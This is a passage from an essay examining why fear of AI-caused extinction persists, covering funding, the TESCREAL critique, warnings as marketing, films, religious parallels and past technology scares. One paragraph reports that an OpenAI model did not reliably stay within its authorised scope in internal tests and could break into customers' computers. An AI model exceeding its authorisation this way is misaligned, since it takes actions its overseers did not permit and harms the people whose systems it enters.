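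Donations can't easily explain why the fear exists outside the community. The $205 million is less than 1% of the $25.2 billion that investors put into generative AI in 2023, so if money determined what people believed, optimism about AI should have prevailed long ago. The AI researchers who told AI Impacts that they had hardly thought about the subject gave the same median risk as everyone else. Open Philanthropy also paid for the adversarial collaboration, whose sceptics remained sceptical. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, which discusses the culture that Ahmed describes, begins with Norbert Wiener's 1960 essay, written decades before the forums or the grants. The community's main contribution was probably to provide salaries, institutes and a steady supply of recruits for work on an old idea.

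### The ideological roots

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres look further back for an explanation. Gebru is a computer scientist who criticised the 2023 pause letter, and Torres is a philosopher who used to belong to the movement they now criticise. The two coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping beliefs and communities: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, the people they describe want to enhance human beings with technology, spread through space, create superhuman intelligence, and give great weight to people who will live in the far future.

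*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises the thesis that the drive to build artificial general intelligence has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, that many of the same discriminatory attitudes survive in the movement to build it, and that the movement's members use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. Some of the history is easy to confirm. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that AI's boosters and its doomers come from the same tradition.

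Brennan argues in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* that the two camps share some assumptions, such as that the future will soon become very strange, but do not form a single ideology, just as Republicans and Democrats don't, even though both believe that voters should choose their leaders. Someone can worry about AI without wanting to live forever or settle other planets. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because a person who believes that AI might kill everyone within 30 years will worry about AI more than about climate change, whatever their philosophy.

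A person can evidently reject the whole bundle and keep much of the fear, as Torres does. Brennan quotes an article in which Torres rejects longtermism but still calls a global catastrophe from advanced technology "almost certainly a matter of when rather than if". Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research.

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on history. According to the abstract of their paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, engineers can test a system built for a specific application but can't properly test something as undefined as "AGI" for safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky would agree that nobody can show such a system to be safe.

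### Warnings as advertising

Some critics think that AI companies warn about extinction because the warnings help their business. A product that could end the world must be very powerful, which appeals to investors. Warnings can also lead to rules that protect established firms. For example, a $10 million licence fee would be a minor expense for a giant company but could prevent a start-up from opening.

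Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) notes that describing AI as dangerous reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build it safely. De and co-authors (2026) describe how companies talk about safety as a strategic discourse, shaped by those with the resources to steer public understanding and regulation. Transformer accuses the companies of "safety-washing", saying their leaders warn that the technology could be catastrophic, present themselves as the responsible people to build it, and conclude that they must build it fast, before someone worse does.

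One early warning about AI worked as publicity, whatever its purpose. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that wrote passable paragraphs, because people might misuse it. Newspapers around the world described it as too dangerous to release. OpenAI released it that November, and no visible disaster followed.

Most Americans don't accept that the warnings of 2026 are marketing. In the September poll for Politico, about half said that AI leaders who warn that the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, according to The Express Tribune. Another 26% thought the warnings were marketing, meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important, and about a quarter chose neither. Landymore calls the doubters a "loud minority" and concludes that the public is largely "buying what AI leaders are saying".

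People can believe that AI company leaders are sincere in warning that their products might kill people, and still reasonably distrust them because they keep making those products. In one poll, 50% of Americans said the leaders' warnings were genuine. Later that month, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 45% had no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 29% had not much, a total of 74%. Only 3% had a lot. If both polls describe the same public, at least about a quarter of Americans think the warnings are genuine and distrust the leaders anyway (50 + 74 − 100).

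The two answers in the Politico poll can also both be true. A founder can sincerely believe that AI is dangerous and notice that saying so helps him raise money. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to start an AI company, so the same person will often have both a sincere belief and a commercial interest.

The warnings seem to have failed as a sales pitch to ordinary customers. Axios cites an NBC News poll from early 2026 in which only 26% of voters viewed AI positively, fewer than viewed the immigration enforcement agency ICE positively. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that by September the companies were "in full panic" because the public disliked AI and hated data centres. The companies have also scrutinised bad news more than good news. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff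 who combed through research for unflattering implications. A former researcher there said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI will be than for discussing the downsides. A company that used fear as its main marketing tool would be unlikely to work this way, though it might prefer its chief executive to make frightening statements in general terms rather than have its laboratory publish them with data.

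The theory that AI companies want rules to protect them from competition doesn't fit the actual rules well. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act place their duties on large developers and spare the start-ups that such rules would be meant to hold back.

Many people have given the same warning with little to gain from it. Turing and Wiener had no AI company, and Geoffrey Hinton left one to speak freely. Jacob Coxon accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives" when he resigned, and NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he gave up shares he would have received by staying. Some critics of the companies do have a financial interest, since Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote a bestseller and non-profits need donations. But these rewards are small compared with what a capable researcher can earn by keeping quiet at an AI company.

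The companies have also taken steps that cost them money. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the training of its latest models, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. The next month it shelved the October release of a new model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Delaying a flagship product gives rivals time to catch up, and a company that only wanted publicity could have issued a warning and still released the model.

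However, these pauses followed break-ins and failed tests. A company that dismissed the risk of extinction might still hold back a model that could break into a customer's computers, if only to avoid lawsuits. So the pauses are good evidence that OpenAI takes loss of control over its current systems seriously, but much weaker evidence about whether its leaders expect human extinction.

### Films and prophecies

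The Blaze's opinion column *AI's PR is in the toilet for good reason* argues that decades of stories about murderous machines trained audiences to associate AI with dystopia, although its author doesn't think fiction is the whole explanation. Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, which introduced the word "robot", already ended with the machines exterminating nearly everyone. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver from Minnesota, cited a more recent example when he explained the fear of AI to the Associated Press, in a report published by the Los Angeles Times. "There was a movie called 'Terminator,' where the robots came back and killed everybody," he said, adding that people relate to it.

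Films give people a ready picture of the danger, but they are probably not the main source of the fear. If they were, most people should worry about machines that turn on us by themselves, as in *The Terminator*. Quinnipiac found that more people worry about humans misusing AI. When Elsey and Moss asked Britons for likely causes of extinction, few named AI, even four decades after the film. Hollywood also sells its films worldwide, yet far fewer South Koreans than Americans are mainly concerned about AI in daily life.

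Scientists have both drawn on fiction and contributed to it. Turing cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, and Wiener wrote of "the catastrophe foreseen by Butler". I. J. Good, who described the intelligence explosion in 1965, later advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a computer kills most of a spaceship's crew, and the computer scientist Vernor Vinge wrote novels himself.

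Fiction may also make the argument easier to dismiss. Film robots tend to be angry or ambitious, like human villains, while in the usual argument a capable system with the wrong goal is enough. The engineer Eric Drexler thinks some researchers make a related mistake. In a forum discussion, he criticises AI safety for an "unconditional anthropomorphism", the unexamined assumption that any sufficiently capable problem-solver will resemble an animal. He adds that the field has mistaken possibilities for inevitabilities.

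In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books by roboticists and futurists with ancient Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. He found that both describe a divided world in which believers feel out of place, a coming transformation that will replace it, and new bodies for those who enter the new world. In the modern version, people copy their minds into machines. Geraci also thought that such promises helped the field win prestige and public money.

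His book is mostly about hope. Its main subjects, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, looked forward to the future they predicted, and its subtitle includes "visions of heaven". The fear of extinction also involves an imminent turning point, but without the salvation, although some people who hold it expect something close to paradise if the problem is solved. Naomi Saphra, an AI researcher, told Transformer that academics used to regard people working on alignment with the suspicion one feels towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

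Fear of AI only partly resembles belief in a religious apocalypse. In a traditional apocalypse, God has decided the outcome and believers can only prepare for it. People who fear AI ask for audits, research funding and treaties, which makes sense only if they think the outcome is still open. Brennan also sees nothing sinister in atheists who look for meaning in improving this world, and notes that they have done so at least since the *Humanist Manifesto* of 1933.

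### A fear that each advance renews

Religious predictions of the end of the world usually name a date, and they usually lose support when it passes. The American preacher William Miller's followers expected Christ to return on 22 October 1844. When he didn't, most of them drifted away, and a minority reinterpreted the prophecy and founded new churches.

Hardly any of the warnings about machines since 1863 gave a date for extinction, so few could fail as Miller's did. Meanwhile, evidence kept accumulating for one premise of the argument, that machines will become more capable. A program beat its author at checkers in Wiener's time, Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and ChatGPT wrote essays in 2022. Each success made the next steps of the argument feel more relevant, though none tested whether a more capable machine would be lethal.

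If this explanation is right, concern should rise after visible advances and fall when progress stalls. The record fits fairly well. There were fewer prominent warnings between Good's in 1965 and Vinge's in 1993, a period that included two long slumps in AI research. *The Terminator* came out in the middle of that period but did not prompt a wave of open letters. In Pew's series, the share of Americans mainly concerned about AI rose sharply in the year after ChatGPT appeared.

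But that share has been flat since then, despite three years of much faster progress than most researchers had forecast. Perhaps most people didn't see that progress. According to Axios, most people find AI only modestly useful, "a more clever Google search", while many of those who build it or use it obsessively worry that it could destroy humanity. An advance in mathematics or cybersecurity may renew the fear among specialists and go unnoticed by everyone else.

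A sceptic can object that people feared what GPT-2 might do, then got used to it and transferred the fear to its successors. This is a fair criticism of anyone who predicted that a particular system would cause a disaster. It does not apply to those who, like Wiener, gave only a conditional warning, but they should still explain how we would recognise the level of ability at which the danger begins.

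### Four other technological fears

Fears of technology often end. Comparing four of them with AI helps to show what it takes.

| Fear | What ended it, if anything | Is there an equivalent for AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer failures on 1 January 2000 (Y2K) | The date passed | No agreed date |
| A particle collider makes a black hole that swallows the Earth | Nature has already run the experiment | No natural superintelligence to observe |
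| Self-replicating nanomachines consume all life ("grey goo") | The leading advocate found that nobody needed such machines | Partly, but companies want autonomous agents |
| Nuclear war | Nothing so far | The same uncertainty, with less agreement on how the harm would happen |

Y2K had a simple cause. Many programs stored the year as two digits and would read 2000 as 1900. Engineers could set a computer's clock forward and see what failed. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong when the date changed. This ended the fear overnight, but people still disagree about whether it was justified. Some credit the repairs, while others point out that countries such as Italy, which had prepared less, also had few failures.

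The fear that a particle collider could destroy the Earth got a better answer than the fear of AI has. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up near Geneva in 2008, opponents sued in Hawaii to stop it. Physicists replied that cosmic rays, some with far more energy than the collider could produce, had been striking the Earth for billions of years. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the planet, whereas one made in a collider might move slowly enough to stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked at white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast-moving black holes. Cosmic rays hit those stars too, and the stars have survived. People who disagreed about nearly everything else could accept this evidence because it didn't depend on trusting the collider's builders.

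The closest parallel is the fear of grey goo. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler warned that tiny machines able to copy themselves from natural materials could spread and destroy the living world, and Bill Joy repeated the warning in *Wired* in 2000. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that such machines were impossible. Drexler never accepted that, but in 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper that removed much of the reason to worry. They argued that small, stationary factories could make the same products without any free-roaming machine that copied itself. Someone might still build a replicator on purpose, but it would be difficult and would have no commercial use.

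Drexler now makes a similar argument about AI, that a system can solve problems without trying to preserve itself. If companies sold only narrow tools that stopped after each task, this might calm people as his argument about grey goo did in 2004. But companies are competing to sell agents that pursue long tasks with little supervision because customers will pay for them, whereas nobody had a plan to make money from grey goo.

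People have feared nuclear war for more than 80 years, and few consider the fear irrational. Nuclear weapons exist, they have been used on two cities, and physicists can calculate what a bomb will do. People disagree mainly about whether leaders will use them. With AI, people also disagree about whether a system capable of causing human extinction can exist, so more of the disagreement is about things that are hard to measure.

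Each of the fears that ended did so because both sides could recognise an answer, whether it was a date, a natural experiment or a safer design that made the dangerous one pointless. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a solution to alignment that experts accept. That would have reassured the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, but nobody has one.

### Where a belief comes from

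In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read *The World Set Free*, a novel by H. G. Wells in which countries destroy each other's cities with atomic bombs. A year later he thought of the nuclear chain reaction, and he tried to keep his patent secret because he knew from the novel what it could lead to. His fear was correct, even though it came largely from science fiction.

The social explanations can all be accurate even if AI is as dangerous as the worriers say, because films, donors and ambitious executives could have spread a true belief as easily as a false one. Philosophers call the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from the genetic fallacy.

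Social explanations matter more when the evidence is somebody's opinion. If a person's salary or friendships would have led them to the same view whether or not the danger was real, their holding that view is weak evidence for it. Critics can fairly raise this point against a poll of safety researchers or a famous executive's p(doom), but not against the five-step argument itself, which anyone can examine without knowing who wrote it.

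The same test applies to sceptics. Yann LeCun worked for Meta for most of the years in which he dismissed the danger, and investors with billions of dollars in AI companies have a financial reason to hope he is right. Engineers may not want to believe that their work could kill their children, and academics once risked their reputations by taking the subject seriously. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the editors of the journal issue that carried Ahmed's paper, who argue that a small group of industrialists limits what computer scientists can say in their own publications. If they are right, that pressure could suppress warnings about AI as well as criticism of those warnings.

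In their study of podcast guests, Koçak and colleagues made no claims about why speakers argue as they do. They found that pessimists supported their conclusions with slightly more premises than optimists, 5.85 on average against 5.47. This difference could be a sign of rationalisation or of thoroughness, and readers would have to check the premises to find out which.
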